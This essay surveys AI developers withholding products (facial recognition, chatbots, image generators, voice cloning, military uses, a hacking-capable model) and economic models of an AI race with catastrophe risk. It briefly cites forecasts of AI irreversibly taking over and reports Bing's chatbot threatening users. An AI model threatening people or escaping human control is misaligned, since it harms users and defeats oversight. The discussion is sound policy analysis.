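The companies that withheld facial recognition from police gave up little. Microsoft said it wasn't selling the technology to American police departments anyway. Amazon had few known police customers, and it kept supplying groups that look for trafficking victims and missing children. NEC, Clearview AI and Ayonix confirmed that they would keep selling to police. According to Biometric Update's *U.S. law enforcement face biometrics market carries on despite splashy announcements*, a Georgetown University researcher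 said that most police contracts were with companies nobody had heard of. SecurityWeek similarly quotes a journalist who investigated European police forces and never saw a contract with Microsoft, Amazon or IBM.

Clearview copied billions of photographs from social media without permission and lets police search them. It looks like the careless rival that critics of restraint warn about, but it had spread before the three companies withdrew, so their withdrawals can't explain that growth. BuzzFeed News identified 1,803 public agencies whose employees had used or tested Clearview before February 2020, often without their managers knowing.

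It isn't clear that the companies that left were more careful about accuracy. In a 2018 test by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Amazon's software wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with police mugshots. Amazon replied that the testers had set the threshold for a match too low. NEC, which stayed, had done well in the US government's accuracy tests. On privacy, Clearview was plainly worse than any of the three.

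Amazon hoped its one-year moratorium would give Congress time to pass a law. A police reform bill would have limited federal use of facial recognition and banned it on body cameras, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The House passed the bill but the Senate didn't. Amazon then extended its moratorium indefinitely, a decision the ACLU (2021) welcomed. American police can still buy the technology from many vendors. In September 2025 federal immigration investigators signed a contract with Clearview, whose database then held more than 50 billion images, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. In the European Union, by contrast, the AI Act has banned companies since February 2025 from building face databases by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet.

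### Chatbots before ChatGPT

Google demonstrated a chatbot called LaMDA in May 2021 but didn't let the public use it freely. Its managers worried about false and offensive answers, and about the harm these could do to Google's reputation as a search engine. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff, finished the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research.

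On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which had an estimated 100 million users two months later. Anthropic opened Claude to customers on 14 March 2023, and Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, a week later. Both companies had held back while nobody else was selling a comparable product, but released their chatbots within four months of ChatGPT's launch.

Anthropic delayed releasing Claude by six to eight months. If it had released Claude in the summer of 2022, the rush of investment that followed ChatGPT might have begun sooner. Nobody can measure the benefit of those extra months. The delay also hurt Anthropic commercially, because OpenAI became the company that most people associated with chatbots.

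OpenAI was not obviously a careless rival, since it had trained ChatGPT with human feedback to refuse many harmful requests, much as Anthropic had trained Claude. Some products released in the rush were worse. Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023, and within days some of the chatbot's replies threatened users.

Google's caution also helped to create a competitor. Two of LaMDA's developers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, grew frustrated that Google wouldn't release it, left in 2021 and founded Character.AI, which lets people chat with invented characters. An AI developer that withholds a product may therefore lose the only people who know how to make it. Character.AI opened to the public in September 2022, before ChatGPT. Families later sued it over harm to teenagers, including a 14-year-old who died by suicide, and in November 2025 it stopped under-18s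 from having open-ended conversations with its characters.

In 2026 Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all sell chatbots to the public and compete for the same customers. Lawmakers mostly responded to the products on sale rather than those withheld. European negotiators strengthened the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared, and California passed its law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, after the deaths of teenagers.

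### Image generators

OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions, in April 2022. The company gave people access gradually from a waiting list, removed explicit pictures from the training data and blocked requests for sexual or violent images. Google announced a similar system, Imagen, in May and didn't release it, citing possible misuse and the prejudices in its training data.

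The start-up Stability AI released Stable Diffusion on 22 August, four and a half months after the announcement of DALL-E 2. Anyone could download the model and run it on a good home computer. Users could switch off its filter for sexual images by changing a line or two of code. OpenAI dropped its waiting list for DALL-E 2 five weeks later. Google waited until 2023 to begin selling Imagen to business customers.

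Stability AI was less careful with the replacement, Stable Diffusion. It could filter the training data for its next version, but it couldn't recall the copies that people had already downloaded. In 2023 researchers at Stanford University found links to more than a thousand confirmed images of child sexual abuse in the public dataset used to train Stable Diffusion.

From August 2022, someone determined to make a fake nude could do it at home. A large company could still add to the harm by making it easier. In late December 2025, people on the social network X discovered that they could reply to a stranger's photograph and ask Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to put the person in a bikini or less. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared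 to show children.

Most of those images came from people who would never have installed Stable Diffusion but were given the tool by X, rather than from skilled users switching tools. The restrictions at OpenAI and Google had therefore probably been preventing some harm, even though a free alternative without a working filter had existed for more than three years. The estimate has weaknesses, since it counts pictures in swimwear as well as much worse ones, and a sample can't show how many of the pictures the subjects had agreed to.

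In January 2026 xAI limited image generation on X to paying users, then said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain and the European Union opened investigations. A US law passed in May 2025 already banned publishing intimate images, real or fake, without consent. Since May 2026 the law has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a complaint. All the large developers now sell image generators and rely on filters instead of waiting lists, but people who want no filter can still use downloadable models and fake-nude apps.

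### Voice cloning

In late 2022, OpenAI developed Voice Engine, which imitates a person's voice from a 15-second recording. OpenAI described the system publicly in March 2024, but allowed only a few partners to use it and said it hadn't decided whether to release it widely. Microsoft and Meta had also built voice cloning systems and kept them from the public.

Three of the world's richest technology companies were withholding voice cloning, but customers could easily buy it elsewhere. The start-up ElevenLabs opened its voice cloning service in January 2023, and within days people were using it to make imitations of celebrities' voices read out abuse. ElevenLabs responded by restricting cloning to paying customers. OpenAI's restraint therefore left the market without a good product for a few weeks at most.

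In 2025 Consumer Reports examined six voice cloning products and found that four, including ElevenLabs, had no meaningful way to check that speakers had agreed to have their voices cloned. Users only had to tick a box or make a similar declaration. OpenAI had required its partners to get the speaker's explicit consent, so a customer who moved to one of those four was choosing a less careful seller. Having to pay a different company a few dollars would hardly deter a fraudster who wanted to copy a grandchild's voice.

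In January 2024 thousands of voters in New Hampshire got a phone call in which a fake Joe Biden voice told them not to vote in the primary. The Federal Communications Commission ruled the next month that the existing law on automated calls covers AI voices. Tennessee passed a law protecting people's voices in March 2024, mainly at the urging of musicians. The ruling and the Tennessee law both came before OpenAI's announcement, so OpenAI's example can't have prompted them. By February 2026 investors valued ElevenLabs at $11 billion.

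### What Anthropic refused the Pentagon

In the cases so far, companies withheld products from the public. In 2026 Anthropic refused to allow two uses of its AI by one very powerful customer, the US defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) documents this part of the dispute unusually well because the government and the company submitted their emails to the court. The department had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms always prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and couldn't directly see what the department did with the model.

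In autumn 2025 the department asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions but kept those two. At a meeting on 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, the department would declare it a risk to the military supply chain, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act, which can force companies to supply the government.

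Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on 26 February to lift the company's limits on fully autonomous weapons and surveillance. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he wrote that fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person, might one day be necessary, but that current AI wasn't reliable enough to run them. He objected to surveillance on principle. American agencies can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble these into a detailed picture of anyone's life. A contract that allowed every lawful use would allow this too.

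On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said no military contractor could do business with the company. Anthropic replied in *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) that the law let Hegseth restrict only the use of Claude on military contracts. The formal letter arrived on 4 March. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei described the letter's scope as narrow and offered to keep supplying the department at nominal cost while it switched away from Anthropic's products.

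### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Department of War on the day Anthropic's deadline ran out. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three prohibited uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The first two sound like Anthropic's limits, but the contract is worded differently.

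The published text allows "all lawful purposes". It says the system won't independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. On its own, that clause doesn't prohibit anything the department's rules permit. As further protection, OpenAI provides its models only through the cloud, runs its own safety filters and involves security-cleared staff. It argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on board. That may be true of a drone whose signal the enemy can jam, but it is less convincing for a weapon with a dependable data link.

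After criticism of the surveillance terms, OpenAI added language on 2 March that prohibits deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies, which was the example Amodei had given. The new text applies only to intentional surveillance and begins with a reference to applicable law, but it goes well beyond a promise to obey the law. The department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement.

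OpenAI, which replaced Anthropic, was not clearly less careful. Its wording is looser, but it has some ability to see and block what happens, whereas Anthropic couldn't enforce its firmer wording. OpenAI says its agreement has more safeguards than any earlier one for classified work, but outsiders can't check this because the work is secret.

If Anthropic had given in, the department could have used Claude with no contractual limit except the law. Instead, it got OpenAI's models with OpenAI's limits. If those limits hold, the refusal may have reduced harm even though Anthropic lost the customer, especially if the public argument helped OpenAI get the language of 2 March. OpenAI says that it asked the department to offer every AI company the same terms and that it opposed Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk.

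### What the courts decided

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a risk under two laws, so two courts reviewed the decision. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, struck down one designation, along with Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. She also found the government's stated fear of sabotage hard to believe, because Hegseth had proposed forcing the company to supply the military a few days before the designation, and the department kept negotiating with it afterwards.

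On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The 2018 law behind it covers the risk that somebody will "manipulate" a product so that it fails. The majority held that manipulation requires no bad motive, and that training Claude to refuse some tasks could count, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). It also found that the department had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that under the majority's reading, whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

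That warning matters for restraint by other companies because a supplier that refuses a customer's terms can expect to lose that contract, but an official declaration that it threatens national security can frighten away other customers too. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The petition was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it, because the court has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018. Employees of OpenAI and Google had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, whereas Smith & Wesson received no such help from people at Ruger.

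### What the refusal cost

OpenAI formally replaced Anthropic within a day, but moving the work took longer. Fortune (2026) reported that the department said in June it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models and would no longer depend on a single supplier. No public record shows whether another company's model has since done either of the two things Anthropic refused.

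The agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, or about 0.7% of Anthropic's annualised revenue of roughly $14 billion that February. The designation threatened much more revenue, because other customers might leave. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

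Yet by the time Anthropic first filed confidentially to sell shares, its annualised revenue had risen to $47 billion, Particle News reported. The company's estimate of its losses could still be right, since revenue might have grown even faster without them. But demand was already straining its computing power, so other customers probably took up much of the capacity that departing ones left. Some members of the public also rewarded the refusal, and Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store that weekend.

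Anthropic's prospectus warned that the government's actions and attitude could cause lost revenue, disruption and damage to its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) also lists the Pentagon among the risks the company described to investors.

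### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it wouldn't sell to the public. The model was exceptionally good at finding weaknesses in software and working out how to exploit them. Anthropic gave it to a group of companies through Project Glasswing so they could repair important software before attackers had similar tools. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) announced access for selected customers the same day. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic had never before published a full safety report on a model without also selling it.

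The model had already found thousands of serious weaknesses, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Simon Willison, a software developer with no stake in the company, thought the restriction sounded necessary and expected similar abilities to spread before long (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*). Holding back also had a commercial attraction, since a company short of computing power loses less by withholding a model that is expensive to run.

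OpenAI partly followed Anthropic's example. A week later, it offered a cybersecurity version of its existing model to vetted users only. But on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement, it released GPT-5.5 to its ordinary customers. The UK's AI Security Institute soon reported that GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on its hacking tests. OpenAI used filters to block dangerous requests and kept a less restricted version for vetted defenders. Filters are easier to get round than a closed list of customers, so OpenAI's release was somewhat less careful than Anthropic's, though much more careful than a release with no safeguards.

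When Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations, it predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within six to 12 months and might release them without safeguards against misuse.

A delay of two or three weeks helps more here than it would with cigarettes, because a weakness that has been repaired stays repaired, whoever gets a hacking model later. But finding a weakness is quicker than fixing it. At the time of the announcement, software makers had fully repaired fewer than 1% of the weaknesses that Mythos Preview had found. The delay was therefore far too short for most of the repairs, though it could have helped more if the partners dealt with the most dangerous weaknesses first. The number they had repaired by the end of April would be the best measure of what the restriction achieved.

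In June 2026 the government itself used export controls to order the suspension of all access to two later Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic sent senior staff to Washington to argue against the order. Such models were soon back on the market. By 1 September Anthropic was selling Fable 5.1 to everyone, according to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*. Fable 5.1 is the same model as Mythos 5.1, except that it refuses risky requests about hacking and biology or passes them to a weaker model. Vetted organisations can use Mythos 5.1 with fewer restrictions.

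### Comparing the cases with cigarettes and guns

Withholding image generators seems most similar to CVS's decision to stop selling cigarettes. Some smokers didn't make another stop for a pack, and many people who would make a fake nude with a tool one click away won't install special software to do it.

Police facial recognition, voice cloning and the Pentagon's contract look more like the case of guns at Dick's. The buyers knew what they wanted, and other sellers were ready to supply it. Anthropic also faced retaliation in the Pentagon case and survived it, as Dick's did, because most of its customers were buying something else.

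Chatbots in 2022 and Mythos Preview fit neither pattern, because at first no other company was selling anything comparable. The developers gained a head start, which ended when OpenAI released a product.

| Product withheld | Delay gained | Who supplied it instead | Later rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police facial recognition, 2020 | None | NEC, Clearview AI and smaller vendors, all already selling | No general US law; EU ban on indiscriminate copying of faces, 2025 |
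| Chatbots, 2022 | 6–8 months for Claude, up to 18 for LaMDA | OpenAI; Character.AI | EU rules for general-purpose models, 2025; California companion chatbot law, 2026 |
| Image generators, 2022 | About 4½ months | Stability AI | US law on intimate images, 2025, with removal duties from 2026 |
| Voice Engine, from late 2022 | A few weeks at most | ElevenLabs and others | US ruling on AI calls and Tennessee voice law, both 2024 |
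| Claude for two military uses, 2026 | Under a day for a new contract, months to move the work | OpenAI, with limits of its own | No new law; courts split over the government's response |
| Mythos Preview, 2026 | About 2 weeks | OpenAI, with filters | Temporary export controls on later models, June 2026 |

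## Models of one AI developer slowing down in a race

Some AI researchers fear that one developer could cause a disaster that ruins everyone, including its competitors, for example by losing control of a very capable AI system. The displacement formula for oil and cigarettes doesn't cover such a disaster. A developer that slows down adds less to the danger, but it may lose the race to a rival and still suffer any disaster the rival causes. Several mathematical models of this choice differ widely on how much one firm's restraint achieves.

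### Cutting safety to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the original model, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the teams' enmity towards each other.

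Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. Cutting safety by a small amount z raises a team's chance of winning by z/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the cut also adds z to the risk of disaster in the races that the team would have won anyway, which are 1/n of the total if there are n teams. A team stops cutting when the gain and the cost are equal:

s × e / μ = 1/n, so s = μ / (e × n)

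If μ and e are both 1, two teams each choose s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, each chooses s = 0.2, and the chance rises to 80%. If two teams mind losing only half as much (e = 0.5), they take full precautions (s = 1).

Armstrong and colleagues assume that all teams choose at the same moment, but their equations also cover the case where one of two teams commits itself to complete safety. If its rival doesn't notice and keeps its safety level at 0.5, the careful team wins only one race in eight, and the chance of disaster falls slightly, from 50% to 44%. A rival that knows about the commitment can choose more safety and still expect to win. Its best choice is about 0.82, which brings the chance of disaster down to 12%. The careful team even does better than in the original race, as long as it can't go back on its promise.

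### Three labs that share the risk

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the period between an AI that can automate machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power, or compute, between serving customers, safety research and research that makes models more capable. Three equations describe its progress:

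1. Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 at a rate of φ(F) × √(xK). K is the lab's compute, which doubles every six months, and x is the share it spends on capability research. The square root means that four times as much research compute only doubles the pace. φ(F) grows tenfold over the period, because better models speed up research.
2. Safety knowledge, S, grows by 0.086 a month if the lab spends 5% of its compute on safety.
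3. The hazard, or monthly rate of catastrophe, is [h(F) + k(F) × the growth rate of F] × e^(−S). The h term is the danger of having a model this capable, and the k term is the danger of training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows yet.

Each year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later stage by about 64%. A slower lab has done more of this research by the time it reaches each level of capability, so the hazard there is lower, but the lab also spends longer at that level. If H is the total hazard over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

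A catastrophe at any lab destroys all of them. Each lab chooses its research share to maximise:

e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (B + Πp)

Here H is the average of the three labs' totals, T is the month the lab finishes, and r is a discount rate of 0.25% a month. B is the business the lab keeps if there is no catastrophe, Π is the prize for commercial leadership, worth 3B, and p is the lab's chance of winning it. If all three labs finish together, each has a one-in-three chance. A lab that finishes a year before two tied rivals has a 55% chance.

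A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay cuts the hazard total on its own path by at least 0.083. Under a common rule that slows every lab equally, a cut of 0.0025 is enough. The racing lab's threshold is higher because it ignores the danger it creates for the other two labs, and because a head start gives it some of their chance of the prize, whereas no lab gains ground under the common rule.

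### Where the numbers come from

Nobody has measured these quantities. Gan took several of them from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of policy proposals from a forecasting group. "For the sake of example", it assumes three companies, 18 months at full speed, and a 75% chance that AI irreversibly takes over, or about 40% under strict safety regulation. Gan then set the size of the advantage from a head start so that three racing labs would each spend 50% of their compute on capability research. The 18-month race with a 75% chance of catastrophe is therefore an assumption, and the model calculates how the outcome changes when labs slow down.

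Under the common rule that is best for the labs, each spends 0.06% of its compute on capability research. They still finish, because their compute keeps doubling, but they take 69 months. The probability of catastrophe falls to 5.8%, which Gan usually rounds to 6%. The paper's 4.1% figure for a common rule assumes that every lab spends 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%, so it isn't the right comparison for the baseline race.

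### When only one lab holds back

Gan then lets one lab slow down while the other two choose whatever suits them best.

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Catastrophe, one lab restrained | Catastrophe, same limit for all | Part of the common rule's gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% | – |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
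| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |

When one lab almost stops, its chance of winning the prize falls from a third to about 1%, and the probability of catastrophe falls by 18 percentage points.

Most of that drop doesn't depend on how the rivals respond. If both had stayed at 50%, the probability would still have fallen to about 61%, because a third of the industry's hazard would have nearly disappeared. Even if both had raced at the model's maximum of 95%, it would have been about 68%, so with these inputs one lab's restraint can't raise the probability.

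This result may be too optimistic about the real world. In the model, the restrained lab's customers and researchers don't move to its rivals, and the rivals' compute grows at the same rate whatever happens. But Google lost two of LaMDA's developers by withholding it. Rivals that gain staff and revenue could buy more compute and go faster.

When one lab drops back, its rivals slow down too, because they have more to lose. Each rival's chance of winning the prize rises from a third to almost a half. Their contest is now closer, so a given head start shifts the odds by about an eighth more than before, which makes speed more attractive. But each rival also expects to end up with about 2.5B instead of 2B, and a catastrophe would destroy all of it. Relative to what a rival stands to lose, the gain from going faster falls by about a tenth.

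Whether rivals speed up or slow down depends on the size of the prize. If the prize were worth half of B instead of three times B, the closer contest would affect rivals more than the larger stake, and they would speed up. For small changes, the baseline is also on the boundary between speeding up and slowing down, so rivals would hardly react if one lab slowed down only slightly.

The 27% figure also reflects how drastic the common rule is. A rule that could delay the labs by at most 12 months would lower the chance of catastrophe to 47% at best. One lab nearly stopping would achieve almost two-thirds of that smaller reduction.

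### How the results change with the inputs

Gan reran the race and the common rule with many different inputs, and the table shows some of these tests. In all but the last, the advantage of a head start stays at its baseline value unless the row gives a different one.

| Change to the baseline | Research share in the race | Catastrophe in the race | Catastrophe under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
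| None | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| Two labs | 11% | 53% | 5.8% |
| Four or five labs | 95% | 81% | 5.8% |
| A head start matters half as much | 8% | 49% | 5.8% |
| Full speed takes 9 months | 95% | 77% | 9.8% |
| Full speed takes 36 months | 33% | 66% | 3.8% |
| Safety research 25% less productive | 95% | 89% | 7.4% |
| Every lab spends 25% of compute on safety | 75% | 54% | 4.1% |
| Full-speed risk of 25% | 50% (assumed) | 25% | 3.8% |

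The common rule always does much better than the race, but the probability of catastrophe in the race ranges from 25% to 89%. Extra safety spending helps less than it would if labs didn't respond by racing harder.

The most important assumption is how productive safety research is. If labs learned nothing from it, slowing down would only prolong the danger, and even a rule common to all labs wouldn't slow them.

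The baseline also requires a fairly pessimistic view of AI. If the risk at full speed is below about 12%, labs won't settle at a 50% research share, however small the advantage from a head start, because impatience alone pushes them past 50%. In surveys Gan cites, AI researchers' median risk estimates are 5% to 10%, though these aren't estimates for a full-speed race.

None of these tests recalculates the effect of one lab's restraint, so the fall to 57% applies only to the baseline. By a rough calculation for the case with a 25% risk, the risk would fall to about 18.5% if one lab almost stopped and its rivals carried on as before. That reduction is still a little under a third of the reduction from the common rule.

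### When two firms can pace each other

In Gan's model, each lab picks one research share and keeps it for the whole race, but real companies can watch each other and change course. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time.

In one model, two firms develop AI while a safety threshold rises steadily, but more slowly than a firm can develop at full speed. There is no danger while the leading firm stays at or below the threshold. The further it goes above the threshold, the greater the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Each firm can race, developing at full speed, or pace, developing only as fast as the threshold rises.

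For example, suppose a racing firm gains one unit of capability a year and the threshold rises by half a unit. Each unit a firm gains raises its own profits by 20% and lowers its rival's by 10%. If both firms pace, their profits grow by about 5% a year. If both race, profits grow by about 10%, five percentage points more. But if one firm paces while its rival races, its profits don't grow, so it would gain ten points by joining the race.

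| Yearly disaster risk from racing | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Both race |
| 5% to 10% | Both race, or both pace |
| Above 10% | Both pace |

An outcome is stable if neither firm would gain by changing its own behaviour. In general, the two boundaries are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, where g is the speed of the threshold, α is the effect of a firm's own capability on its profits, and β is the effect of its rival's capability on those same profits. Where the risk rises during the race, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with the constant risk that would make racing worth the same.

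In the middle range, both firms would be better off if both paced, but a firm that expects its rival to race will race too. A promise to slow down could matter a great deal here if it changed what the rival expected. Below the range, neither firm could credibly promise to pace forever, because either would gain by breaking the promise.

### Why a leader may pause alone

In this model, only the leading firm's capability creates risk. If the leader slows down, the risk stops growing immediately, even while its rival catches up. The leader gives up its lead for a safer future, provided that the rival also slows down once it has caught up.

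Fudenberg and Koh work through a case in the middle range, with a leader at the safety threshold and a rival slightly behind. If the leader paces until the rival catches up, and the rival then races on, the leader ends up with about 1.5% less than if it had raced all along. If the rival paces too, the leader ends up with about 7% more, by the same equations. The leader therefore does better on average by slowing down first if it thinks there is at least a roughly one-in-six chance that the rival will pace too.

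When the risk is above the upper boundary, the leader gains from slowing down briefly, even if its rival never does. But a leader already far above the threshold may keep racing, because safety would take too long to catch up and the danger would continue in the meantime. A firm that is behind can't reduce the risk by pausing, because it isn't creating the risk.

### Hidden progress

AI companies use new models internally before they release them, so a rival may not learn about a model until months after it is built. Fudenberg and Koh add such a delay to their model of the race. A firm that secretly starts racing can build a lead before the other firm notices and responds, and a longer delay allows a larger lead.

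In the earlier example, with a disaster risk of 5.5% a year, the firms can keep pacing only if the delay is no longer than about a year. At 7%, they can tolerate a delay of nearly five years. Pacing can survive any delay if the risk is above the upper boundary, and it fails even without a delay if the risk is below the lower one. Outside evaluators with access to unreleased models could shorten the delay, which would make mutual restraint easier.

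*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, shows that faster detection doesn't always help. In its model, a firm that stops can never restart, and its rival finds out only after a random delay. If detection is too slow, both firms may race until disaster strikes, because a firm that stops first falls behind a rival that doesn't yet know it has stopped. Trust also matters, because each firm suspects that the other might be a type that never stops. When trust is moderate, faster detection can make each firm wait for proof that the other has stopped rather than stop first. Stopping first makes sense again only when detection becomes faster still.

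### An experiment on falling behind

These models assume that firms calculate their interests correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people actually behave. They recruited participants online and analysed the choices of 338, who played in pairs as rival technology companies.

In each round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and the players split the prize if they were level. But a winner who had chosen unsafe development might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this grew with the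 share of unsafe choices, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

From the second round onwards, players chose unsafe development 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices, but the data supported neither prediction.

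The clearest pattern was that players copied each other. The odds that a player chose unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so. This is some evidence that one firm's restraint or carelessness encourages the same in another.

The result in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen safe development, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, but this was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. When a player had just made an unsafe choice and the opponent a safe one, players who were ahead were instead estimated to be more likely to make another unsafe choice. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their predictions had failed, and they warn that the associations may not be causal.

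The experiment also leaves out the harm an AI catastrophe could do to people other than the developer who caused it. A setback hurt only the winner who had taken the risk, so a careless player's accident could not hurt a careful opponent.

### Why the models disagree

The models differ most in whose work creates the danger. In Gan's model, every lab adds to it, so any lab can reduce it by slowing down. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, only the leader can reduce it. If that is closer to the truth, one of three tied labs would not directly reduce the danger by stopping, because the other two would still be in the lead. It could help only by persuading them to slow down too. Most of the 18-point improvement in Gan's baseline would disappear.

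The number of firms matters for a similar reason. In Gan's model with two labs, if one nearly stopped and the other carried on unchanged, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 53% to about 33%. With five labs, it would fall only from 81% to about 74%. Fudenberg and Koh study just two firms, which makes it easier for a leader's pause to change the whole race.

A larger risk generally favours restraint, because firms have more to lose. But *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner gains a large advantage, and finds that fear of coming second leads players to deploy early however large the shared catastrophe would be. Fudenberg and Koh avoid this result partly because their firms earn profits throughout the race and lose them all in a disaster, so a firm has something to protect even when it isn't ahead.

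The models seem to disagree most about how much rivals should know about each other. Armstrong and colleagues find that teams take more risks when they know each other's capabilities. With two teams and the same values as before, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because the leading team cuts its precautions when it learns that its rival is close behind. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, openness makes restraint easier. Gan goes further and finds that if all labs published their capability research immediately, they would slow to the pace of the common rule, since none could get ahead. In practice, labs publish late, and their research also reaches foreign rivals.

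Separating two kinds of information resolves much of the conflict. A firm that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to hurry, especially if it has only one decision to make. But if it learns that the rival has slowed down and would notice if the firm sped up, it has a reason to slow down too. A developer that pauses would therefore do more good by letting outsiders check how it uses its compute than by announcing how capable its unreleased models are.

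## Safety pledges and training pauses at frontier AI developers

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, have promised since 2023 to hold back in certain circumstances. In 2026 two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, stopped some of their training, but only for weeks. By then Anthropic had dropped the strongest of the promises.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted AI models into safety levels by the harm they could do. Each level required safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. For example, if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have the next level's safeguards ready. If its models improved faster than its safeguards, Anthropic would temporarily stop training more powerful models.

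This conditional commitment required Anthropic to hold back only in stated circumstances, which concerned its own models and safeguards. It therefore applied whatever competitors did. The one exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was close.

Anthropic never announced a pause under this policy. When it announced the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) explained that it had defined the lower levels in detail and left level 4 and above largely blank, hoping to fill them in later. In May 2025 it activated the safeguards for level 3, including classifiers, which are programs that screen requests and answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. By the company's own account, the policy made it develop them. This is plausible, because a team that can't launch a product without a safeguard has a reason to help finish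 it.

### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

The third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause training regardless of what competitors did. Two days later, Anthropic kept another unilateral limit by refusing the Pentagon's terms. The Pentagon agreement provided a tiny part of its revenue, while a long pause in training could have made it lose its place among the leading developers.

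Anthropic gives three reasons for the change. Its tests couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before the studies ended.

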